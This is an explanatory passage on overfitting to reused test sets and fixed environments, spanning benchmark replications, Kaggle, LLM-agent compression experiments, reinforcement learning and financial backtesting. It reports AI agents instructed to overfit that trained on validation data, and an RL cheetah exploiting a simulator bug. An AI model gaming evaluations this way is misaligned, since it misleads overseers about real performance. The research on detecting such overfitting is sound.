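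Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and slipped to third, while AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th.

Recht and colleagues divide the difference between old and new error into three parts:

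old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap comes from fitting models to the old test items, and the distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old and new images. Sampling error, about one point either way with 10,000 images, is too small to explain the drop. If the adaptivity gap were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because researchers had more time to tune them on the same test set. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

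These slopes need careful reading because a classifier near 100% accuracy has few points to lose. Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and a normal distribution turns the difference between them into a chance of success. On that scale, the better CIFAR-10 classifiers no longer show smaller losses. Seven representative ones, with old scores from 85.6% to 98.4%, all lose between 0.42 and 0.47 standard deviations. On ImageNet, the best classifier loses slightly more than AlexNet, 0.36 against 0.31, though a wider range of difficulty among the new images could explain that. The slopes are therefore weak evidence that better classifiers are more robust, but there is still no sign of the large, growing loss that heavy overfitting would cause.

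A further experiment supports the distribution gap as the main cause. The team had paid workers to say whether each candidate image showed its supposed class, then built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool. The sets differed in how often workers had agreed that an image showed its class.

| How the team chose the new images | Average share of workers who selected an image | Change in accuracy from the old test |
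|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random among images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected images | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled images from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. A small change in how people chose the images therefore changed accuracy by about as much as the entire drop. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning on the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Testing this requires new images from exactly the same distribution as the originals.

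Kaggle usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public and a private part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the private score closely followed the public one in all but one, where the split was not truly random.

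They then looked at the top 10% of submissions, which had the most opportunity to overfit. The differences were somewhat larger but typically still below one percentage point. Two more competitions stood out, one with a public test set of only 90 items and the other with about 4,000 items from the brain recordings of just seven people. In several competitions the gaps were too large to be pure chance, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. But a test set of hundreds of thousands of items makes even a tiny gap statistically significant.

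Contestants also knew that the private part would decide the ranking, so they had a reason to distrust small gains in the public score. The result may therefore not hold when people are rewarded for the public score itself.

### Why reuse did so little harm

The size of the test sets explains part of this. In the most popular accuracy competition, the public part of the test set had 249,344 items. At that size, even the random-label attack with 1,000 lists would gain only about 1.4 points.

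Other explanations concern how people search. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it. A team that adopts a change only when it is clearly better than the previous best makes little use of small differences in score. Recht and colleagues add that normal practice produces a limited range of models. Researchers train networks on one training set with similar algorithms and discard any that fit it badly, so they could never produce the attack's final list, which bears no relation to the images. Recht and colleagues considered their results too weak to favour either explanation, but noted that many of the CIFAR-10 networks made the same errors.

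When models make many of the same errors, chance inflates the best score less, as in the calculation for correlated scores. Mania and colleagues developed this idea into a formal bound in 2019, and Feldman and colleagues showed in the same year that test sets with many classes are harder to overfit. The second result might help explain the ImageNet results, but tasks with two classes don't get this protection.

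These explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that real searches reach far fewer distinguishable models than the worst case allows. In 2021, Arora and Zhang proposed measuring this by the number of words needed to describe the final model to an expert who has never seen the test results. If a short description is enough, the model cannot depend on many details of the test set, however long the search was.

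### Squeezing a search through a few words

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using AI agents that were copies of the language model Claude Opus and could write and run code. Unlike a human researcher, who cannot forget a year of leaderboard results, a new copy of an agent has only its instructions and what it learned in its original training.

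The theory extends the bound for fixed lists. Suppose that the final model depends on the validation set only through a description, that there are D possible descriptions, and that this set of descriptions was fixed in advance. For errors measured between 0 and 1, every description leads to a model whose validation error is within

√( ln(2D/δ) / (2n) )

of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the search does not appear in the formula.

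In the first experiment, an agent called the explorer tried to improve a model on a task for up to several hundred rounds. It saw a validation score after each attempt but never the validation examples. Each time it reached a new best score, a second agent condensed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the reproducer, received that prompt and the training data but no validation data, and had to build the model from scratch.

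The eight data sets covered census incomes, artificial gene-expression data, sentence sentiment, image classification (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two answers people prefer. The explorer's validation score stayed close to its score on a separate held-out set throughout, so there was little overfitting. Of 41 new best models, the reproducer matched 38 with either prompt length. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompts left out necessary details.

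The prompts read like notes between specialists. The one for sentiment named a well-known pretrained language model and a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. For language modelling, the agents abbreviated about 30 design choices. This still worked at 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the prompt no longer included the batch size and other key settings. With an empty prompt, reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did convey the later improvements.

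A reproducer counted as successful if its score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, so 89.3% accuracy would have been enough to match an explorer at 94%. Overfitting on these benchmarks is usually only one or two points. The experiment therefore shows that most of the performance fits into a short description, but a small amount of overfitting could have gone unnoticed.

The formal bound for prompts is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 32-token prompts and 5,000 validation examples, it permits a gap of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the bound counts every possible string of tokens, almost all of them nonsense. A tighter version would need a good estimate of how likely an expert is to write each prompt.

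### One bit of feedback

In the second experiment, the explorer received only one bit per attempt, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This feedback resembles the Ladder's, but it omits the rounded score and requires no minimum margin of improvement. On all eight data sets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well on held-out data as those with full scores, or slightly better.

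Here the bound applies to the explorer's own models. The agents had at most T = 50 attempts and 7 improvements, both fixed in advance. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so by the j-th improvement the feedback can have taken at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

forms, the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 attempts. N_j is 1 for the first improvement and about 14 million for the seventh. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, at 95% confidence for all of them together. The growth is slow because the margin depends on the logarithm of N_j.

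For classification, Bertran and colleagues use a tighter calculation, because accuracies near 100% vary less from sample to sample than accuracies near 50%. The table gives the resulting margins for the final models.

| Task | Validation examples | Final validation accuracy | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Gene expression (artificial) | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
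| Sentiment | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 point |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Across all checkpoints, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and held-out accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. The margins are narrow enough to establish that the best models were truly better than the early ones, but not to rank two models half a point apart.

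### Agents that overfit on purpose

If the compression account is right, gains from exploiting the validation set will be lost when compressed into a short prompt. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximise validation performance "at all costs" and gave them the validation examples. They also shrank the validation set on five tasks (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10), and on two tasks they added wrong labels that an agent could memorise to raise its validation score.

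The explorers soon began to train on the validation examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the validation result at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. As a test for exploitation, the method therefore detected every case, with a false positive rate of 9%.

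That is a good result for detecting crude exploitation, but it was easy to obtain because the reproducer had no validation examples and so could not have trained on them, whatever the prompt said. An explorer that sees only scores can overfit only through its choice of settings, and a short prompt can pass those settings on to the reproducer. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of overuse. They also note that a language model may have seen parts of these public data sets in its original training, which would give it information that neither restriction controls.

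### Tuning on the test set itself

Textbooks forbid tuning on the test set, but widely used code for image and language models does it anyway, often because the official test labels are secret and researchers use the validation set for both tuning and testing. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this matters. They used two image benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight network designs for each. They ran every search 30 times with new data splits, trying 30 random configurations each time, and trained 36,000 models in total.

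In every search, they picked two configurations from the same 30 trained models, one by validation score and the other by test score. The gain from test-tuning is the difference between the two configurations' test scores. Because the candidates were the same, this difference is due entirely to how each configuration was chosen.

The table compares the average gains with the best-of-k formula. The last column shows how much test-tuning would gain if all 30 configurations were equally good and their errors were independent.

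| Benchmark | Test examples (about) | Average gain | Range over the eight designs | Gain if all 30 were equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 736 | 1.1 points | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.5 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 509 | 1.8 points | 1.3 to 2.8 | 4.2 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.0 to 1.6 | 2.7 |
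| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.2 to 0.9 | 1.8 |

The gains are largest where the test sets are smallest, as the formula predicts, but they are only a quarter to a half of the predicted size. One reason is that tuning on validation scores and tuning on test scores often led to the same configuration. This explains almost all of the 48% of CIFAR-10 searches in which test-tuning gained nothing.

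In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated searches. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the inflation is comparable to ordinary experimental noise. This comparison slightly understates the problem with test-tuning, because averaging over repeated searches reduces noise but doesn't remove a consistent upward bias.

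Test-tuning changed the rankings more when only one design used it. When all eight designs used it, the order stayed the same on three of the five benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of nearly equal neighbours swapped places. The top-ranked design never changed. When one design used test-tuning and its rivals used validation scores, it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the 40 cases. Test-tuned results are therefore fairly safe to compare with each other, but not with results tuned on validation scores.

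The study used random search, so it provides little evidence about adaptive search. It measures how much luck contributes to the best of 30 scores, but not the effect of accumulating information from earlier scores, which makes the leaderboard attack work. Fregonara and colleagues list this as a limitation and expect that methods that learn from earlier scores could produce larger gaps. Bertran and colleagues' agents did learn from earlier scores and hardly overfitted, but they had at least 5,000 validation examples on every task, far more than the small language tasks in Fregonara and colleagues' study.

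### Fresh items from the old source

Both 2026 studies measure overfitting with new items from the same source as the old ones. Bertran and colleagues randomly split a standard evaluation set into validation and held-out halves for six of the eight tasks, and used separate parts of one collection for the other two. Fregonara and colleagues drew training, validation and test examples from a single pool for each benchmark. Like Saturday's orders in the warehouse example, such data can show that a configuration is overfitted to particular items, but not that it suits only their source.

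Fregonara and colleagues also scored their chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on the new images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Test-tuned configurations averaged 86.12% and validation-tuned ones 86.16%, so the small advantage of test-tuning disappeared. Both had scored about 94% on the original data. Switching to the new images thus lowered accuracy by nearly eight points, compared with a tenth of a point for the choice of selection rule. Comparing the two rules could not reveal this drop because it affected both alike.

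The compression bound has the same limit, because it compares the validation score only with the true average over the distribution that supplied the validation examples. In the warehouse, "give up after 45 seconds" takes only a few tokens. A reproducer could follow it without seeing any validation orders and match the original's performance in the same building. A short description therefore rules out memorisation of Friday's orders, but the configuration may still depend on every route being shorter than 40 seconds.

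## How one fixed environment favours specialised configurations over robust ones

The rule "give up after 45 seconds" scores higher because of the building it is tested in, and this advantage recurs on every run there. The noise model used so far treated such gains as another source of error, alongside lucky seeds and lucky test items. Repeating the test averages out luck, but repeating it in the same building doesn't remove the building's effect. A search that scores every configuration in one building may therefore choose a configuration that does worse almost everywhere else.

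### Three parts of a score

Write the score of configuration i in environment E on run r as

s = m_i + g_i(E) + e_ir.

The *robust merit* m_i is the configuration's average over the whole target distribution, such as the forty customers' warehouses. The environment-specific gain g_i(E) is how much better or worse this building suits the configuration than the average building does, and it averages zero over the target distribution. The run-to-run noise e_ir comes from things that change between runs in the same building, such as the order in which parcels arrive, and it averages zero over many runs.

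Suppose the designers average R runs per configuration. If the gain has a standard deviation of β_i across environments and the noise has one of σ, the variance of the average score around the merit is

β_i² + σ²/R.

Only the second term shrinks as R grows. With β_i = 8 and σ = 12, the typical error is 14.4 points after one run and 8.9 after ten, and no number of runs will bring it below 8.

Whether an improvement counts as a gain or as noise depends on what the designers keep fixed. If the simulator always starts from seed 7, a rerun reproduces exactly the same random events, so they are as fixed as the building itself.

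### Seventy points against sixty

Suppose the designers try two kinds of configuration and repeat each test until the noise is negligible. Robust configurations deliver 70 parcels per shift on average, with a standard deviation of 3 between buildings. Specialised ones average 60, with a standard deviation of 15. The robust configuration wins about 74% of one-to-one comparisons.

A larger search instead favours the specialised configurations. Let c_k be the average of the largest of k standard normal draws, as in the calculation for equal classifiers. The best of k robust configurations then scores 70 + 3c_k on average, and the best of k specialised ones scores 60 + 15c_k. The specialised group leads when c_k exceeds (70 − 60)/(15 − 3), or about 0.83. Three configurations of each kind are enough, since c_3 is about 0.85.

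| Configurations of each kind | Best robust score, on average | Best specialised score, on average | Chance that the winner is specialised | Winner's average in a new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 26% | 67.4 |
| 3 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 49% | 65.1 |
| 10 | 74.6 | 83.1 | 83% | 61.7 |
| 50 | 76.7 | 93.7 | over 99% | 60.0 |

The last column follows from the definition of the gain. A new building suits the winner no better than average, so the winner's expected score there is its merit, which is 70 or 60 depending on its kind. With fifty of each kind, the designers see a score of about 94 but can expect 60 in the next customer's warehouse.

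A configuration drawn at random from the list would average 65, so with ten or more of each kind, the search does worse than a random draw. This is more serious than an inflated score because the choice itself is harmful.

Careful measurement can make this worse. Suppose each run also carries noise with a standard deviation of 15, and the designers score fifty configurations of each kind only once. The winner is then specialised about 60% of the time and averages 64 in a new building. If they repeat every test until the noise averages out, the winner is almost always specialised and averages 60 there. The specialised group's only advantage is its wide spread, which noise partly hides because it affects both kinds equally. Averaging over runs in the same building removes the noise and so restores that advantage.

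These results assume that the gains are independent and have a bell-shaped distribution, that the two groups are equally large, and that the configurations more sensitive to the building have lower merit. The last assumption matters most, because if both groups were equally sensitive, more searching would help on average.

The larger the difference in merit, the more configurations it takes for the specialised ones to match the robust ones. If the specialised ones averaged only 40, it would take about a hundred of each kind, and if they averaged 10, about two million.

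The gains are not independent when many configurations exploit the same quirk. If every specialised configuration's gain came from one short corridor, all fifty scores would rise and fall together, and a specialised configuration would win only about 13% of the time. With a bell-shaped distribution, very large gains are rare but possible. If no quirk could add more than 10 parcels, the best specialised score would be 70 and a robust configuration would nearly always win. But if a bug counted each parcel twice, a specialised configuration would win even in a very small search.

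Real configurations do not divide neatly into specialised and robust ones, so experiments are needed to measure how large the gains are. The navigation robot's good transfer after 1,000 trials suggests that they can be small.

### Environment overfitting in reinforcement learning

In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues call environment overfitting "method overfitting" and trace it to the habit of reporting scores tuned on a few environments.

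A fixed environment can also hide the value of a robust design. Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated this in their later work on evaluation overfitting with tile coding, a technique that divides the range of each observation into cells and learns a value for each cell. Ordinary tile coding requires the range to be set in advance. An adaptive version stretches its cells to cover whatever the agent has observed so far. Adaptation helps little in a single environment, because a designer can find the right range by trial and error and enter it by hand.

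Whiteson and colleagues generated many variants of three classic control tasks, with different observation ranges, amounts of noise and starting conditions. They compared the adaptive version with one that used a fixed range wide enough for every variant, and with a "cheater" that received the correct range each time. For each version they tried 3,024 configurations on 25 variants of a task and tested the best one on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. Because they designed the variants to favour adaptation, the experiment shows that testing in a single environment can miss such a benefit, but not how often this happens.

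Tuning alone can produce the extreme case mentioned earlier, an algorithm with the best policy already written into it. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) imagine an algorithm that treats every number in its policy as a tuned parameter, so that tuning does all the learning. Standard comparisons would not penalise it, because they ignore the data that researchers used for tuning. Ordinary tuning also builds knowledge of the environment into an algorithm, though to a lesser degree. For instance, a well-chosen exploration rate reflects how hard it is to find rewards in that environment.

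Something close to this happened with Atari games. The emulator that researchers used for years was deterministic, so the same sequence of button presses always produced the same game. A method called the Brute exploited this by building long sequences of presses and keeping those that scored best. It was open-loop, meaning it never used the screen to decide what to press, yet it competed with methods that learned to play. In 2018 Machado and colleagues recommended that the emulator sometimes repeat the previous button press instead of carrying out the new one. With this change, the Brute's scores fell sharply, because one unexpected repeat puts the rest of a memorised sequence out of step. Almost all of its original score had therefore been environment-specific gain.

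*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that common ways of adding this kind of randomness do not necessarily prevent overfitting, or even reveal it. Randomly repeating a button press, for example, varies the run but leaves the levels, maps and opponents unchanged.

### Seeds and tasks, measured separately

Besides Acrobot, Eimer and colleagues tuned an algorithm on Pendulum, where the system has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. Lower scores are better. With one tuning seed, the configurations that random search selected averaged 89 in tuning and 168 on new seeds. With ten tuning seeds, the averages were 145 and 150, so the gap had almost closed. With five, however, the gap was wider than with one, with averages of 135 in tuning and 398 on new seeds. Results varied so much between the five-seed searches that a few failures probably account for the high average.

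Eimer and colleagues conclude that extra seeds help only up to a point, because scoring each configuration on many seeds makes the search harder. The search method also mattered. PB2, which trains a group of agents together and adjusts their settings during training, averaged 78 on its single Pendulum tuning seed and 841 on new ones. On a set of simulated robots, random search overfitted to the tuning seeds when its budget grew from 16 training runs to 64, while DEHB improved fairly consistently on both tuning and test seeds.

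Changing the seed does not change the task. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) examined both seeds and tasks in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran four algorithms on six small control tasks, with 48 or 72 configurations per algorithm and 250 runs of each configuration on each task. They then drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 studies. In each simulated study, they tuned the algorithms separately for every task and then ranked them. The table shows how often the ranking was wrong.

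| Task | 3 runs per configuration | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Errors occur at low numbers of runs partly because the noise is often far from bell-shaped. With the default settings of the DQN algorithm on Cartpole, about 70% of runs ended with a return near 20 and about 30% with one near 250, for an average of roughly 89. Three runs would all end near 250 about 3% of the time. If 48 configurations were all this erratic, there would be a 73% chance that at least one had three such runs and appeared nearly three times as good as it was.

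A hundred runs per configuration almost eliminated these errors, as the formula for run-to-run noise suggests, but did not ensure that the settings would work well on other tasks. In another experiment with 100 runs per configuration, Patterson and colleagues chose the settings on two randomly selected tasks and tested them on all six. The ranking of the algorithms varied widely depending on which two tasks were selected. On Lunar Lander, settings tuned on other tasks were likely to do worse than random actions, especially for DQN.

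Patterson and colleagues also looked for the single configuration of each algorithm that did best across all six tasks. The DeepQ algorithm had seemed reliable when tuned for each task, but with a single configuration it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. To compare results across tasks, they converted each score to the share of all runs on that task that scored lower. On this scale from 0 to 1, switching from task-specific settings to a single configuration lowered scores by up to nearly 0.4.

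Patterson and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign of environment overfitting, but some of it comes from noisier selection, because they chose the task-specific settings from all 250 runs and the shared configuration from only three. Settings tuned for Cartpole are also well fitted if Cartpole is the only task of interest. The experiment with two tuning tasks is therefore better evidence for the claim at issue, because it tested the settings on tasks that weren't used to choose them.

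The transfer experiments with Agar.io mini-games, described earlier, agree that the size of the effect depends on the algorithm.

### Trading rules and a single history

Researchers who simulate trading rules on past prices (backtesting) have only one history to work with. Rerunning the same rule on the same prices gives the same profit, so there is no run-to-run noise to average out, and any part of the score that doesn't reflect the rule's merit comes from that particular history.

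A longer history is some help. Over y years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard error of about 1/√y, so the best of N independent ones averages c_N/√y. Bailey and colleagues turn this around to find the minimum backtest length, the number of years that keeps the average best ratio down to a chosen level L:

y ≈ (c_N / L)², which is less than 2 ln N / L².

For L = 1, seven strategies require about two years of prices, and a thousand require more than ten. Bailey and colleagues call this minimum length necessary but not sufficient, because a backtest on a longer record can still be overfitted.

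They illustrate the danger with a seasonal trading rule that has four tuned parameters: the day of the month to buy or sell, the number of days to hold the position, the loss at which to get out, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. They tested all 8,800 combinations on a random walk of 1,000 daily prices, or about four years, so no rule could have had any merit. The best combination still had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1% that its true ratio was below zero.

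If the 8,800 combinations had been independent, the best ratio would have averaged about 1.9. But many of them hold positions on the same days, so their results are correlated. A best ratio of 1.27 over four years is about what one would expect from a hundred independent strategies. This is a rough estimate from a single random walk, but it shows why the number of combinations can be much larger than the number of separate chances to be lucky.

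The *deflated Sharpe ratio*, from Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects the test for the number of trials. Instead of asking whether the winner's ratio is convincingly above zero, it asks whether the ratio is convincingly above what the best of N strategies without skill would reach. When returns follow a bell curve, the comparison is roughly

z = (observed ratio − expected best ratio without skill) × √y.

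With N = 100 and four years, the expected best ratio is 1.26. Using this as the benchmark instead of zero lowers the seasonal rule's z from 2.5 to about 0.02, so the rule no longer appears significant. The full method also corrects for lopsided returns and frequent extremes, which make an ordinary Sharpe ratio less reliable.

The correction requires an honest count of the trials, which published backtests rarely include. Bailey and colleagues compare the omission to an old fraud in which an adviser emails a market forecast to 1,024 people, telling half that prices will rise and half that they will fall. Each month the adviser drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats this with the rest. After ten months, one person has received ten correct forecasts and doesn't know about the other 1,023 recipients.

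### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines that probability as the chance that the strategy with the best in-sample result ranks below the median of all the strategies out-of-sample. The definition covers selection among strategies, not the fitting of the model inside each one, so it applies only to the outer loop.

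In the warehouse example with fifty configurations of each kind, the winning configuration would rank below the median in a new building about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a configuration chosen at random.

With a single history, researchers have to create the second environment by dividing up the first. The procedure works as follows:

1. Put the profits of all N strategies in a table with one column per strategy and one row per period.
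2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, for example 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks as in-sample data, find the best strategy on them, and record its rank on the other half.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks, and count how often the winner ranks below the median.

There are 12,870 ways to split sixteen blocks into eight for in-sample data and eight for out-of-sample data. Each half serves in both roles across these splits. The two halves are always the same length, so a difference in length can't explain a drop in performance. Keeping the rows of each block together preserves patterns that last for days or weeks.

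In one of the paper's examples, all the winners had positive in-sample Sharpe ratios, mostly between 1 and 3, but about 78% of them lost money out-of-sample. The probability of overfitting was 74%. For a real investment strategy, only about 4% of the winners ranked below the median out-of-sample, and about 3% lost money. Selecting from past data can therefore work even in finance, and the procedure can distinguish such a case from an overfitted one.

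Bailey and colleagues prefer this to an ordinary hold-out, where researchers set aside part of the history for a final test. Experienced researchers already know how markets behaved in the years they set aside, and a short hold-out gives a noisy result. For a strategy that trades weekly, the 1,000 observations that some statisticians recommend would take about 20 years to collect. They also object that a hold-out ignores the number of strategies tried, but that number cannot bias a test on data that nobody knows about or consults until the choice of strategy is final.

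Recombining blocks also has a weakness, because every block comes from the same history. A rule that exploits a condition lasting the whole period, such as falling interest rates, will rank well in both halves, so the estimated probability of overfitting will be low. The rule can still fail when the condition ends.

In finance, the strategy with the best past returns may even do worse than average in later years. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose returns were pure chance and found that selection made no difference to later returns, which averaged zero. They then forced every strategy to have the same average return over the whole period. A strategy with an unusually good first half then had to have a poor second half, so the one selected on the first half tended to lose money in the second. That constraint is artificial, but they found the same pattern in strategies whose accumulated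 profits tended to drift back to a long-run level, because a search picks such strategies when their profits are at a peak. The practical effect depends on how strongly the profits of real strategies drift back in this way.

### When the environment is an opponent that learns

A simulated building or a price history stays the same however often a search uses it, but some opponents adapt. Libratus, a program that beat professional poker players in a 120,000-hand match, used the time between sessions to work out new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. Each test of a strategy gives such an opponent a chance to repair the weakness that the strategy exploits, so g_i(E) can shrink while the designers are measuring it.

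In *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, Lyu and Xu (2026) study a player who tries strategies in practice games, decides when to stop, and then picks either one strategy for the next game or none. A pick is correct if the strategy's chance of winning that next game is at least a target q. The player wants to keep the probability of a wrong pick to at most ε, and to make a correct pick with high probability if a good strategy exists.

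Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on wins and losses can meet both aims. This includes the obvious rule of stopping once a strategy has won often enough. The opponent sees the same results, so it can foresee when the player will stop and can repair its own weakness just before the game that counts. Randomising the final choice does not help, because the opponent can still foresee when it will come. The player has to make the stopping time itself unpredictable. In Lyu and Xu's method, the player draws a secret threshold at random beforehand, accumulates evidence that the strategy is above the target, and stops when the total passes the threshold.

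This protection is expensive. Let Δ be the margin by which a strategy starts above the target. Leaving out constant factors, the number of practice games needed to check one strategy is

q(1 − q) / (εΔ²).

If the opponent were known never to change, the factor 1/ε in the number of games needed would be only ln(1/ε). With q = 0.6, Δ = 0.05 and a risk of a wrong pick of ε = 5%, the player needs about 1,900 games against an opponent that might change and 290 against one known to be fixed. Reducing the risk tenfold raises these numbers to about 19,000 and 510. The player needs the larger number of games even if the opponent never adapts, because no record of past games can rule out a change before the next one. No method can succeed unless the strategy's advantage also lasts for about as many games as the check takes. These are worst-case results, and they assume that a weakness the opponent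 has repaired stays repaired for as long as the player keeps using the same strategy.

Lyu and Xu tested their full procedure, which first screens several strategies and then checks a promising one, on recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a simple bot. The bot counts how often the player repeats a move or switches in either direction, predicts the most frequent choice and plays against it. From round 100 of each match, the procedure replaced the human player and looked for a strategy with at least a 55% chance of winning the next round. With a budget of 80 further rounds, it made a correct pick in 8.81% of replays and used about 73 rounds on average. With 200 rounds, the rate of correct picks fell to 1.55%. Under both budgets, it made no pick in most replays. The larger budget allowed a first screening of 32 rounds instead of 2, and by the end of that screening the bot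 had often learned the strategy being tested.

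## Exploits that sit in the tuned parameters rather than in the policy

A search can raise a score in one environment without changing what the policy learned. In the invented warehouse, the exploit is the 45-second limit in a settings file. Real cases are harder to classify because settings affect what a policy learns, and therefore how it acts. To classify them, we need a definition precise enough for an experiment to refute.

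### A definition and three tests

Take a configuration λ that does well in the evaluation environment E, and a configuration λ′ that differs from it only in the value of one tuned parameter. Train a policy under each. The parameter *carries an exploit* if training was honest in both cases and

S(λ; E) > S(λ′; E), but

average of S(λ; E′) ≤ average of S(λ′; E′) over environments E′ from the target distribution.

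Changing the parameter removes the in-sample advantage without reducing performance elsewhere. Training is honest if the learning algorithm runs as designed and nobody adds data or rewards meant to produce the exploit.

The second inequality is necessary because almost any parameter can ruin performance if it is set badly. A learning rate so high that the robot learns nothing would also remove the advantage, but that wouldn't make the old learning rate an exploit.

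The definition suggests three tests:

- **Swap test:** keep the environment, change the configuration and retrain. If the advantage disappears, it depended on the configuration.
- **Relocation test:** keep the configuration and retrain in other environments. If the advantage appears there too, the setting is simply a good one.
- **Frozen-policy test:** keep the trained network and change the parameter without retraining.

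Suppose the warehouse designers retrain the robot under two time limits in two buildings and count the parcels it delivers per shift.

| Time limit | Tuning building (no clear route over 40 seconds) | Second building (some routes take 60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80 | 55 |
| 90 seconds | 74 | 70 |

The shorter limit gains 6 parcels in the tuning building and loses 15 in the second, a difference of 21. Any merit a limit has in both buildings cancels out of this difference, which therefore measures only how differently the two buildings suit the two limits. If every customer's building resembles one of these two, the shorter limit is better on average only if more than 15/21 of them (about 71%) resemble the tuning building. If the share is lower, the shorter limit is worse on average and contains an exploit.

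A tuned parameter can either hold an exploit or cause the policy to learn one. The frozen-policy test helps distinguish these cases by changing the parameter after training. Raising the trained robot's time limit from 45 to 90 seconds immediately gives it time for the distant parcels, so the exploit was in the setting. Changing the learning rate after training has no effect because the robot no longer uses it. If an unusual learning rate led to an exploit, the exploit must now be in the network's weights.

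### The cheetah that broke its simulator

HalfCheetah is a standard test in which a simulated two-legged animal must run right as fast as possible. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) tuned a learning algorithm called PETS on it. PETS trains neural networks to predict how the body will move. A planner uses these predictions to test several hundred action sequences, refines the best ones over a few rounds and acts on the result. The predictions and the planner together make up the policy, with no separate policy network, so a setting such as the planning horizon still affects the animal's behavior after training.

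Each learner made 300 attempts of 1,000 steps, with forward speed as the reward. The searches scored a learner by its average return (total reward per attempt) over the three latest attempts. They tuned either three network-training settings, including the learning rate, or five planner settings, and left the rest at an expert's values.

The most successful method during the search was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After every five attempts, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their networks, data and settings. It then randomly changes the copied settings.

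Some of the tuned learners switched their simulated cheetahs from running to cartwheeling, which was far faster. When the search tuned the planner, most learners under random search or a cautious variant of population-based training had final returns around 10,000. The five best learners reached about 50,000 when population-based training tuned the network settings. Some cheetahs rolled so fast that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow, because a number grew too large for the computer to represent. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a bug that let forward speed grow without limit.

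Two results suggest the settings were responsible. Automatic tuning improved PETS's final return about tenfold over the settings an expert had tuned by hand for this environment. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 40 learners that differed only in their planning horizon. Those with short horizons did well for the first ten attempts but never learned the faster gaits.

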